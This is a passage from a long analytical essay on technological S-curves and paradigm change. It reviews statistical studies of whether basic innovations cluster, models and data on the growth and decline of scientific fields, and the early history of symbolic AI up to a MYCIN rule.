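Sood and Tellis's broad definition of a technology can hide S-curves. They count all disk drives as magnetic storage, whatever their size and whether their heads are ferrite or thin-film. Christensen found S-curves for each type of head, but Sood and Tellis's data combine them with every other improvement in disk density in a single record. A jump in that record could be the steep part of a component's S-curve. The same problem arose with the separate generations of lithography machines.

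Sometimes the steps are so small and frequent that the choice between a staircase and a smooth curve hardly matters. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), a blog post on the economics of data storage, points out that progress in magnetic disks is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. It also questions the use of density as the measure, because people who store large archives care about bytes per dollar, and density accounts for only about three-quarters of the fall in that cost. New drives also start out expensive. When the post appeared, the latest 4-terabyte drive cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, against 4.3 cents for the less dense 3-terabyte model it was meant to replace.

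Sood and Tellis checked this for printers by using resolution per dollar instead of resolution alone. Only one new technology overtook its rival, when inkjet passed dot-matrix in 1987, and the pattern was similar to that in the other markets. They could not get prices for every technology and year, so they checked only one of the seven markets.

Foster plotted performance against research effort, but none of the three studies by Sood, Tellis and their colleagues does so. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on research spending. On a chart against effort, years in which nobody worked on a technology take up no space, so a long plateau can disappear. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years. Many engineers may have tried to improve them and failed, which would mean that returns to research fell and later recovered without a new scientific principle.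 That would count against Foster. But it could equally be that few people were trying, in which case the returns may never have fallen.

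## Dates of basic innovations: do new paradigms arrive at random or in response to decline?

Individual cases give conflicting evidence on whether the decline of one technology prompts its successor. Whittle started on the jet because of a presumptive anomaly, while piston engines were still improving, but Germany mass-produced jets because its work on faster piston aircraft had failed. Economists have looked for a more general answer by dating hundreds of major innovations from two centuries and checking whether they cluster after economic downturns.

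### Random and induced arrival

Suppose that new paradigms arrive at random, at a steady average rate. The number arriving in each period then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ per period, the probability of exactly j arrivals is:

Pr(j) = exp(−μ) × μ^j / j!

If innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate of two per period, about 14% of periods will have none and 5% will have five or more, so random dates look bunched. If ten innovations fall at random among ten decades, the chance that each decade gets exactly one is about 1 in 2,800. Counts of such random arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Statisticians can therefore test whether dates are more bunched than chance would make them by checking whether the variance of the counts exceeds the mean.

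If new paradigms arrive at random at a steady rate, the time since the last change also doesn't affect the expected wait for the next. In a field that changes paradigm every 20 years on average, that wait is another 20 years whether the last change was yesterday or 30 years ago. But if decline brings on new paradigms, their rate of arrival rises as returns to research in the old paradigm fall, and a long wait is a reason to expect a change soon.

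### Mensch's depression trigger

The search for bunches of innovations goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in a 1939 book described the growth of industrial capitalism as a series of waves of roughly 50 years, each beginning with radical innovations such as the railway. Simon Kuznets reviewed the book a year later and objected that Schumpeter had neither shown that such innovations bunch together nor explained why they should.

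In 1975, Gerhard Mensch compiled a list of "basic innovations", meaning those that start new industries rather than improve existing ones, and found clusters in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. He also found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than the innovations that put them to use. He argued that firms leave new inventions unused in good times because they can make money from the technologies they already have. When profits collapse in a depression, they have little choice but to try the new ones. Under this depression-trigger hypothesis, a depression induces basic innovations across the whole economy at once.

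Clark, Freeman and Soete criticized Mensch's list of basic innovations in 1981. As Silverberg (2003) recounts in *Long Waves*, Mensch had taken his cases somewhat arbitrarily from a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, who wrote mainly about inventions and never claimed that their sample was representative. The dating was also a problem, since one list may date the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing. A difference of a few years can move an innovation from a slump into the recovery, and Clark and colleagues thought basic innovations were most common early in the upswing.

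Patent records also seemed to contradict Mensch, since Jacob Schmookler had found in 1966 that inventive activity follows growth in demand. But most patents cover improvements in established industries, so firms could patent more improvements in a boom and still save their radical projects for a slump.

### Kleinknecht's two waves

Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, conceded that the narrow clusters Mensch found were partly a product of Mensch's data, but defended a looser version of the claim. He pooled Mensch's list with two others, by van Duijn and by Haustein and Neuwirth, giving 311 cases. He counted an innovation once for each list it appeared on, so the cases on which the compilers agreed had the most weight. The lists were not fully independent, because the later compilers knew Mensch's, but Kleinknecht found a similar pattern when he left Mensch's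 out.

He found little sign of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century. After that he saw two, each 10 to 15 years ahead of a long economic upswing. Assuming a lead of 12 years, he used his dates for economic growth to place the innovation waves at about 1881 to 1901 and 1927 to 1962. He used a t-test to compare the average number of innovations per year in these periods with the average in the periods between them, and concluded that chance could not explain the differences.

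Silverberg gives several reasons to doubt this. The t-test assumes that the counts follow a normal distribution, which small counts of rare events do not. The number of recorded innovations also trends upward, which Silverberg and Lehnert estimated in 1993 at between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the list. At 1% a year, the trend alone would make the average for 1927–62 about 36% higher than for 1901–27. (It would work against Kleinknecht in the comparison between 1881–1901 and the period that followed.) A more basic objection is that any random series has stretches above and below its average. If a researcher chooses the boundaries between periods knowing something about where those stretches are, a test will tend to find that the periods differ.

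Kleinknecht partly answered the objection by taking his boundaries from economic growth rather than from the innovations themselves. He chose the 12-year lead himself, but he reported similar results with 10 and 15 years, so the exact figure mattered little. Still, two waves are a very small sample for concluding that innovation leads growth at all.

### Poisson regressions on 213 years of innovations

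In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) replaced the t-test with methods designed for count data. They merged the lists by van Duijn and by Haustein and Neuwirth, counted each innovation once, and used the earlier date when the lists disagreed. The resulting series runs from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight basic innovations a year.

They compared two families of models. In a Poisson regression, the expected number of innovations changes smoothly over time, for example along a curve such as:

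ln μ(t) = a + b × t + c × t²

Each year's count then follows a Poisson distribution with mean and variance μ(t). A negative binomial regression has the same kind of trend but allows a larger variance, μ + α × μ², and reduces to the Poisson model when α is zero. If α is positive, the counts are "overdispersed", so years with many innovations and years with none are both more common than in a Poisson model with the same trend.

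The negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better than Poisson models with a trend of the same or greater complexity. Basic innovations therefore cluster, even after allowing for their rising number. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular period in the clusters, and no tendency for a year with many innovations to lead to another. The data supported only the weakest definition of clustering they tested, and they concluded that writers who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

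Two years later, de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same series. They added sine waves to a Poisson regression and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Their fitted trend rises from about 0.3 innovations a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976.

The cycles are less convincing than the trend. De Groot and Franses tried 66 cycle lengths and kept the ones that fitted best, and by their own tests the 13-year and 34-year cycles are not statistically significant. With 66 attempts, a cautious threshold for significance would be 0.05/66, or about 0.0008, and only the 61-year cycle, with a p-value of 0.0001, meets it. That p-value is probably too low, because a Poisson model underestimates random variation if the counts are overdispersed, as Silverberg and Verspagen had found them to be. The series also covers only three and a half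 61-year cycles.

The cycles also do not consistently support Mensch. De Groot and Franses found that innovation peaked near the low points of the economic long wave from 1883 onwards, as his depression-trigger hypothesis requires, but that innovation and the economy reached their low points together before 1850.

### Clusters without cycles

Overdispersion can easily arise without a cycle. Suppose a coin toss each January sets the year's arrival rate at either one or three innovations. The average is two a year, but the variance is three, with two coming from ordinary Poisson variation and one from the changing rate. The record will have more years with many innovations and more with none than a Poisson series with the same average, but last year's count will not help predict this year's.

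*Negative binomial regression*, a statistics tutorial, gives two causes of such extra variance. One is that the rate differs between periods for reasons the model leaves out, as with the coin. The other is contagion, in which one event makes further events more likely. For innovations, the first cause could include wars, new universities or changes in patent law. It could also include uneven data collection. Kleinknecht acknowledged that researchers may investigate some periods more carefully than others. Their lists would then show more innovations in those periods even if the true rate were constant.

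Random search can also produce clusters. *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, also by Silverberg and Verspagen, represents possible technologies as points in a space, where researchers search at random near the best existing ones. In percolation models generally, one new link can make a whole region reachable, so steady effort can bring results in bursts. Silverberg reports that more radical innovations are also more clustered in this model, as they are in the historical record.

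The apparent 50-year cycle may partly result from the length of the data record. *When is a Wave a Wave?* (Silverberg, 2005) points out that many economic and political series fluctuate more at longer time scales, with no preferred period. In a record of such a series, the largest apparent cycle will be about half as long as the record. Twentieth-century economists found cycles of 50 to 60 years in 100 to 150 years of data, and political scientists found longer ones in 500 years of data.

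Long swings in the economy can arise without clustered innovations. Silverberg and Lehnert built a simulated economy in which innovations arrived at random at a constant average rate and then spread slowly through investment in new equipment. Output still fluctuated strongly over 40 to 60 years, though with no strict period. In their model, innovation was almost uncorrelated with productivity growth at the same time but was a good predictor of productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, and the influence ran only from innovation to the economy.

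A similar delay in the real economy would weaken the best evidence that depressions trigger innovation. If innovations lead to a boom a generation later, a cluster of innovations that arose by chance will often fall in the slump before the boom, even though the slump didn't cause the cluster.

### Barriers and breakthroughs

Ayres explained clusters of innovations by arguing that a field advances until it meets a barrier set by the laws of nature or the properties of materials, and that a breakthrough then makes further innovations possible. His clearest example is steel. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, but turning pig iron into steel in large quantities takes at least 1,540°C. Raising a furnace from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was therefore worth little compared with raising it from 1,500°C to 1,550°C, which crossed that threshold. In the 1850s Henry Bessemer did this by blowing air through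 molten iron, so that the burning carbon heated it further, and an American named Kelly found the same solution at about the same time. Cheap steel then made possible large suspension bridges, skyscrapers, barbed wire and tin cans.

Simultaneous inventions are evidence against purely random arrival. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, working in different cities, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Ayres inferred that experts can often see an opportunity coming, even if its exact date is very hard to predict. But the event that creates the opportunity often happens in another field. Practical aircraft, for example, became possible only once there were light engines, and the aircraft industry only once there was cheap aluminium, which in turn required large supplies of electricity. Timing of this kind is neither random nor a response to decline in the technology being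 replaced.

Ayres expected returns to research to fall between breakthroughs, perhaps after a brief rise while researchers build up shared methods. His best figures on research effort come from oil refining. In 1913 the first process for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol doubled the petrol from each barrel, after research costing $92,000. Three later processes cost about $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to bring into use, and improved the fuel's performance by 22%, 35% and 25%, or roughly $320,000, $310,000 and $590,000 per percentage point. Returns therefore fell steeply after the first process, held steady between the second and third, and fell again with the fourth. The fuel's performance did not improve further after 1942.

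Rayon tyre cord, one of Foster's cases, shows a similar decline. The first $60 million of research raised its performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25% and the last $25 million by 5%. By then nylon was already better. The returns to research effort on rayon did collapse, but this cannot have caused nylon's arrival, because nylon was already on sale.

Ayres thought his theory compatible with Mensch's. Firms have little reason to gamble on radical technology while their markets are growing, but more when they face saturated markets or a depression. In 1987 he considered it increasingly clear that some clustering of innovations had occurred, but he left open whether the cause was economic, technological, political or accidental.

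### When refinement stops paying

Several economists have formalized the same intuition in models of how researchers divide their effort. Boyan Jovanovic and Rafael Rob published one in 1990 that distinguishes extensive search, which looks for new technologies, from intensive search, which refines the ones already found. In Ola Olsson's later model, incremental research uses up a stock of technological opportunity. When incremental research is no longer profitable enough, researchers turn to riskier radical work, which can replenish the stock.

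Suppose, for example, the first refinement of a technology is worth 20 per unit of effort and each later one is worth 20% less than the one before. Radical search has a 1% chance per unit of effort of finding something worth 600, so its expected value is 6 per unit. The sixth refinement is worth 6.6 and the seventh only 5.2, so researchers who know these values will switch to radical search after the sixth.

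In the model, the old paradigm's decline determines when researchers start looking for a new one, but not when they succeed. The search takes 100 units of effort on average, with a 10% chance of success within the first ten units and a 37% chance of no success within the first hundred. Real researchers also have to guess the value of both refining the old paradigm and searching for a new one. These guesses can differ widely, as they did among disk-drive makers who disagreed about ferrite heads.

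In some models, a new paradigm arises in response to diminishing returns in the old one. In a model by Li, which Silverberg summarises, scientific discoveries start new paradigms, and innovations within each paradigm then bring diminishing returns. Both kinds of model produce long swings in growth, so observing such swings does not show which kind is correct.

Lists of basic innovations cannot easily show whether new paradigms arrive at random or in response to decline, because they pool many industries. Suppose that each of 50 industries changes paradigm about once every 50 years, strictly in response to its own decline. If the industries decline at different times, the combined list will contain about one innovation a year, at dates that look random even though every innovation was a response to decline. The list will show waves only if many industries decline together, as Mensch believed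 they did in depressions. The Poisson regressions are therefore evidence against an economy-wide trigger, but only weak evidence about whether decline leads to a new paradigm within a single field.

Technologies may decline together more than they arrive together. *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution* found less clustering at the low points of the long wave than Mensch had indicated, and stronger evidence that technologies reached saturation at the same time than that they emerged at the same time. If shared decline were enough to bring successors, their arrivals should have clustered too. The comparison is imperfect because saturation there refers to adoption, not to returns to research.

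### How many paradigm changes a test needs

A better test would use the times between paradigm changes in one field. If the average wait is 20 years, random arrival means a constant rate of 5% a year. Induced arrival can be modeled with a rate that starts at zero after each change and rises in proportion to the time since then. For the average wait to still be 20 years, the rate t years after a change must be π × t / 800 per year.

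| Years already waited | Constant rate: arrivals per year | Constant rate: average wait still to come | Rising rate: arrivals per year | Rising rate: average wait still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20 years | 0% | 20 years |
| 10 | 5% | 20 years | 3.9% | 12.9 years |
| 20 | 5% | 20 years | 7.9% | 9.2 years |
| 30 | 5% | 20 years | 11.8% | 7.0 years |

Twenty years after the last change, a forecaster would expect to wait another 20 years on average if new paradigms arrive at random, but nine if they arrive in response to decline.

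The likelihood ratio compares the two hypotheses by dividing the probability of a set of waits under the rising rate by their probability under the constant rate. Three waits of 12, 20 and 28 years look quite regular, but they favour the rising rate by less than 5 to 1. This evidence is suggestive, but a modest prior preference for the constant rate would cancel it.

If the rate rises in this way, each wait multiplies the ratio by a typical factor of 1.33. Three waits give odds of only 2.3 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 11 waits, or 12 dated changes of paradigm. If the rate is constant, about five waits are enough to give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a constant rate, because a single very short or very long wait is strong evidence against a rising rate.

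These are optimistic estimates. They apply only if the analyst knows the average wait beforehand, everyone agrees on what counts as a change of paradigm, and the rate rises steeply with the time since the last change. If the rate grows only with the square root of that time, the test needs about 27 waits instead of 11.

Few fields have a record that long. Even optical lithography, which Adner and Kapoor divided into eight generations, provides only seven waits, and AI research has changed its main approach fewer times than that. Combining several fields gives a larger sample, but the analyst has to assume a typical wait for each. If fields with short and long waits are treated as one, their combined record will look more irregular than any single field's, and a rate that rises within each field could look constant.

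## Scientific fields: growth, saturation and replacement in the publication record

Scientific papers carry dates and citations, so they form a much denser record than any list of inventions. The historian Derek de Solla Price used this record in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* to argue that the growth of science as a whole followed an S-curve and had started to slow. Later researchers have counted papers and authors field by field, looking for signs that a field is growing, ageing or giving way to another.

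### Price's forecast

The numbers of papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing almost a million-fold in 300 years. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, attributed this growth to existing papers leading to new ones. An average paper received about one citation a year, and each new paper required about 12 citations. Every 12 papers therefore led to roughly one new paper a year, a growth rate of about 8%.

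Growth like this has to end. In the best-known passage of his 1963 book, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, Price calculated that another hundredfold increase would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away and expected growth to follow a logistic curve instead.

Price thought the bend had already begun, because the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further below the old trend since about 1950. He estimated that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling periods, whatever the ceiling, and so put the "virtual breakdown" between 1980 and 1995. On a logistic curve, growth from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes roughly three doubling periods, by which point the growth rate has fallen to half its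 original value.

The breakdown did not come. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found these rates of growth in the total number of publications:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

The scientific literature grew faster after 1952 than in the 70 years before. Price had allowed for this, since he expected developing countries to keep the world total doubling while growth in rich countries stalled. But British publications grew by 6.8% a year until 1959, 8.65% from then until 1983 and 6.4% after that. Growth in Britain slowed at about the time Price predicted, though only to a rate well above the world average. Goodstein's *The Big Crunch* (1994) argued that the exponential expansion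 of science had ended about 25 years earlier, but world publication counts don't show that break either.

The statistical case against a logistic curve is weaker than the table suggests. Bornmann and colleagues compared one exponential curve with one logistic curve over the whole record. The exponential fitted better for all publications and for the life sciences, but the logistic fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. Both fitted far worse than a series of exponentials with a different rate in each period. The researchers did not fit a logistic curve to the years after 1952 alone, so their average rate for that period could hide a slight slowdown in growth.

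Price's arithmetic also still holds. The literature grew about 15-fold between 1963 and 2018, or 5.08% a year, and at that rate it would complete his hundredfold increase in about 2056. He may have been wrong only about how early the slowdown would start.

He also raised the possibility, noted in The New York Review of Books' 1963 review of his book, that a curve can "escalate", meaning that conditions change and a new curve starts from the ceiling of the old one. If scientific fields do this, the total can keep growing exponentially even though every field saturates, and only separate counts for each field would reveal the saturation.

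### Ideas that spread by contact

Since the 1960s, researchers have modelled the growth of fields with equations from epidemiology. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) surveys many of these models, including one by Goffman and Newill in which a new subfield recruits scientists from its parent field.

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, fitted one such model to six fields, among them cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions and H5N1 bird flu. They divided scientists into four groups. S is the number who might take up the idea, E the number who have met it and are learning it, I the number who publish on it, and R the number who have stopped. With N for the total, the groups change as follows:

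dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

New scientists arrive at the rate Λ, and active authors recruit others at the contact rate β. Learning takes 1/κ years on average, though further contact with active authors shortens it at the rate ρ. Authors then publish on the topic for an average of 1/γ years. One active author in a population new to the topic therefore recruits β/γ others, which epidemiologists call the reproductive number. If β is 0.5 a year and authors stay active for ten years, the reproductive number is five.

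The number of authors working on an idea levels off in an S-curve when few people are left who might take it up. If enough new people keep arriving, growth looks more like a straight line. In Bettencourt and colleagues' study of two rival theories about the early universe, the total number of authors on cosmic strings followed an S-curve, while the number on inflation rose almost linearly. About 15% of the authors in the two fields had published on both.

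Inflation overtook cosmic strings after precise measurements of the cosmic microwave background and of distant supernovae favoured it, but cosmic strings still attracted hundreds of papers and new authors every year. Research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, grew during the public alarm over that disease and slowed in the late 1990s when funding ran short. Its growth followed the typical S-curve, but lack of money contributed at least as much to the slowdown as any shortage of things to discover.

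The model fitted all six fields extremely well. The close fit is weak evidence that ideas spread by contagion, because the model has nine adjustable numbers, including the starting size of each group, and can produce either an S-curve or a straight line.

Bettencourt and colleagues also looked for a sign of returns to research. In each field, the number of new papers in a year followed a simple rule:

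new papers = C × (new authors)^α

If α is above 1, the number of papers grows faster than the number of new authors, which the researchers read as a sign of opening opportunities. If α is below 1, each new paper takes more people, which they read as a sign of a dying subject. For example, when the number of new authors doubles, an α of 1.2 gives 2.3 times as many papers and an α of 0.8 gives 1.74 times as many. They found fields of both kinds, and that a breakthrough or a major change in funding could move a field from one kind to the other.

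The exponent is a doubtful measure of a field's health. Established authors write many of a year's papers, but the rule is based only on newcomers, so α depends partly on how many authors a field already has. Larger teams also lower α. If papers that once had two authors now have four, a field needs more newcomers per paper even if its rate of discovery hasn't changed.

### Feynman's diagrams and Kuhn's crisis

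An earlier study tested contagion models on a case that historians know almost person by person. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, followed Feynman diagrams, the drawings of particle interactions that became the main tool for calculation in high-energy physics. They searched the leading physics journals of three countries page by page for authors who used the diagrams, from 1949 to 1954 in the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 in the Soviet Union. They then fitted three models and estimated the reproductive number from each:

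| Country | Without a learning period | With a learning period | With a learning period and sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 38 | 18 |
| Japan | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| Soviet Union | 6 | 53 | 19 |

Japan ranks first in every model, which fits what historians know about its well-organised young physicists. The numbers are unreliable because they change by a factor of three or more with the choice of model. They are large mainly because physicists rarely forget a useful method, and six years of data cannot show how long people will keep using one.

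The data were even less useful for predicting the outcome. Influential physicists resisted the diagrams, and in Moscow Lev Landau called it "immoral" for a student to chase such fashions. When the model included sceptics, it fitted the early years equally well whether the diagrams or their opponents eventually won, so the researchers had to specify in the model which side had won.

The case of Feynman's diagrams also bears on Kuhn's claim that a crisis comes before a revolution. *Scrutinizing Science*, a 1988 collection edited by Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan, tested Kuhn's theory directly by breaking it into separate claims and comparing each with historical episodes. With the diagrams, trouble clearly came first. Physicists had known since the 1930s that their quantum theory of electromagnetism gave infinite answers beyond the simplest approximation, and by 1947 several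 groups were trying different remedies without knowing if any could work in general. Freeman Dyson then used the diagrams to show how the infinities cancelled.

But the remedy let physicists keep quantum electrodynamics and finally calculate with it, so this is one of the crises that, as Kuhn allowed, end with the existing paradigm still in place. Inflation also began as an answer to a known problem, since theories of the early universe predicted far too many magnetic monopoles. Research on H5N1 began in earnest when people first caught the virus in 1997, which was a reason outside science. These few cases show that new work can start with or without a crisis, but not how often revolutions need one. None of them clearly replaced one paradigm with another.

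Kuhn also expected young scientists to convert first. More than 80% of the early users of Feynman diagrams in each country were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and older physicists mostly did not retrain. But that share partly reflects how young the field was, since American graduate enrolment in physics was doubling about every six years. There is stronger evidence that physicists learned the method from one another. Almost every early user had repeated contact with other users, and only one known group learned it from print alone. Dosi and Nelson's point about tacit knowledge therefore applies even to a technique published in journals.

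### The rise and fall of 72 fields

Case studies cover only fields that somebody found interesting. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, used 1.46 million papers from arXiv, an online repository where authors label each paper with one or more subject tags from a fixed list. They treated each tag as a field and measured its share of the year's papers up to 2018. The share rose quickly and fell slowly, along a curve with two adjustable numbers, the year of the peak and a width w:

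share in year t = exp(−z − exp(−z)) / w, where z = (t − peak) / w

The width of the curve, w, determines how long growth lasts. A field takes about 1.3w years to reach its peak, measured from the point where 2.5% of the area under the curve lies behind it, and then about 2.3w years to fall back to the same height. With a width of five years, it would rise for six and a half years and decline for more than eleven. Widths varied a good deal, with securities pricing rising and falling quickly and materials science slowly.

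The fit was good for 66 of the 72 fields analysed, but the choice of fields made this likely. Of the repository's 175 tags, Singh and colleagues kept only those with at least ten years of data and a single peak at least three years from either end of the record. This excluded fields that were still rising in 2018 and fields that revived after a decline, so the sample could not contain a reset, which would appear as a revival.

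A field's share of arXiv can also fall while its output holds steady or grows. The repository doubled in size about every six years, so a field whose share halved in six years was still publishing as many papers as before. Some of the change in shares also reflects when each community began to use arXiv. High-energy physicists adopted it early and computer scientists came later, which would make physics appear to decline even if physicists worked at a constant rate.

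Administrators usually wait until a community exists before adding a tag. Most tags date from the repository's first years and cannot show when their fields began. Collaboration is a more natural way to date a field's beginning. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) mapped who wrote papers with whom in eight fields from their beginnings to maturity, looking for the point at which scattered groups join into one connected network.

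Singh and colleagues also compared people who entered early with those who entered late:

| Average | Earliest stage | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Subject tags per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields an author works in over a career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Share of an author's papers already behind them | 8% | 60% |

A field's pioneers seem to be young generalists in small teams, while latecomers seem to be established specialists in large ones. The finding about youth may be an artefact, because the study measured careers by papers in the repository, so a senior physicist who joined in 1992 would count as a beginner. Early users also had more years to post papers and try other fields. Teams have grown in most of science, so some of the difference in team size probably reflects when the papers were written rather than the age of the field.

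The study's most useful result for S-curves is that papers received the most citations while their field was still growing, before its share peaked. This was also true of citations within the field in the first five years. Influence per paper therefore began to fall while the field was still attracting a growing share of attention, a change that a count of papers would not show.

### Crowded fields

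In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers and argued that a field's size can itself slow its progress. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, summarises their finding that as more papers appear each year, citations go increasingly to established work and a new paper is less likely to become one of the most widely cited. Readers who cannot keep up with the new papers rely on the works they already know.

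If this is right, a rival to the leading approach will have the most trouble getting noticed when the field is largest and best funded. But Chu and Evans's evidence cannot easily distinguish this effect from ordinary maturity. A field's list of classics may be stable because the field is stuck, or because the classics are right and scientists doing what Kuhn called normal science keep citing the work they build on.

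Genetics offers evidence that when researchers crowd into popular topics, they leave good problems untouched. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that researchers neglect highly promising human genes that they could study with existing technology. It attributes this neglect partly to grants, career prospects and the supply of laboratory materials. Returns on the popular genes could therefore fall for years even while the field as a whole still had discoveries to make.

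### The dispute over disruptive science

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made a broader claim in 2023, that papers and patents in every major area had become less disruptive. *Pandora's Box* (2023) gives the scale of their study as 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. They used the CD index, which asks whether later work cites a paper alone or together with the older work it drew on:

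CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older work, the index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The index runs from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for a paper that makes people stop citing that work.

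Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must be zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left 972,161 papers with that score out of the published charts, but the averages still included them.

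Records with missing references became rarer as databases improved, which is enough to lower the average disruptiveness score. If 10% of early papers have no recorded references and therefore score 1, and the rest average 0.02, the overall average is 0.118. If the share of such papers later falls to 2%, the average drops by two-thirds, to about 0.04, even though no paper has become less disruptive.

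When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline in science almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers and 100 patents that were recorded as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Park, Leahey and Funk responded to an early version of the criticism by pointing to their robustness checks, one of which compared the real citations with randomly shuffled ones. Holst and colleagues found that the shuffled citations showed nearly the same decline, because shuffling did not change the papers recorded as having no references.

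The criticism is convincing for papers, because a trend that survives random shuffling can't be evidence about how scientists use earlier work. It is less clear for patents, because removing the faulty records reduced their decline substantially but did not eliminate it. A flat index also doesn't show that science is as productive as ever, because a very valuable paper can still score low if people keep citing the work it improved, as physicists did with quantum electrodynamics.

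### Papers as a measure of effort

Paper counts measure research effort better than the returns to it, so they would belong on the horizontal axis of Foster's chart, which shows effort. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that individual output, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen in a century. If each scientist publishes at a roughly constant rate, the number of papers mostly tracks the number of scientists, which depends on how many people governments and firms will pay.

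Bornmann and colleagues also warn that scientists can split one result into several papers and that quality varies. Researchers may rush into a field after a breakthrough, an epidemic or a new grant programme, and the publication count looks much the same in each case. A decline is just as ambiguous, because researchers leave when the problems become too hard, when they have solved them, or when funding moves elsewhere.

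Price did not think that scientific progress was proportional to the number of papers. The New York Review of Books reported his estimate that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. In 1965 he also conjectured that the stature of a field grows with the logarithm of its size. On that assumption, exponential growth in papers brings only steady progress. He took the idea from the psychology of sensation, where equal steps in perception require equal percentage increases in the stimulus. He had no independent measure of scientific progress to test it against.

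## Symbolic AI and expert systems: rise, stall and decline

Price could measure scientific progress only by papers and citations, but AI researchers also build programs that others can test. Symbolic AI, the first approach to dominate the field, produced one program that chose antibiotics about as well as specialists and another that saved a computer manufacturer millions of dollars a year. It later lost its lead to neural networks, an approach about as old.

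### Intelligence as symbol manipulation

Symbolic AI treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, claimed that a system that does this "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They and John Shaw had written Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*.

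In Kuhn's terms, Logic Theorist was an exemplary solution. The program represented a problem in symbols and searched for permitted steps that led to the answer. Researchers then looked for other problems they could state the same way. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) describes how this approach spread to linguists, who wrote grammars, and to vision researchers, who wrote algorithms that detected edges and corners and built symbolic descriptions of objects from them.

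Dosi's definition also covers the principles and materials that a paradigm selects. Symbolic AI took its principles from logic and had to work with small, slow computers. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the approach dominated because computing was scarce, so programmers had to reduce the world to a few symbols and then use reasoning to make up for what they left out. If Sun is right, symbolic AI would have lost ground as computers became cheaper even if its returns had never fallen. The argument is plausible, but Sun makes it in hindsight and without measurements.

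Early programs relied mainly on search, but medical diagnosis and similar problems seemed to require knowledge of the subject. From the late 1960s, researchers therefore began to write that knowledge down as "if-then" rules. An expert system combined rules drawn from specialists with a general program for applying them. Researchers advanced along this trajectory by adding more rules and covering more subjects.

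### An inference in MYCIN

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. One of the rules that Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints can be paraphrased like this:

- If the identity of the organism is not certain, and
- it is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic,
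- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

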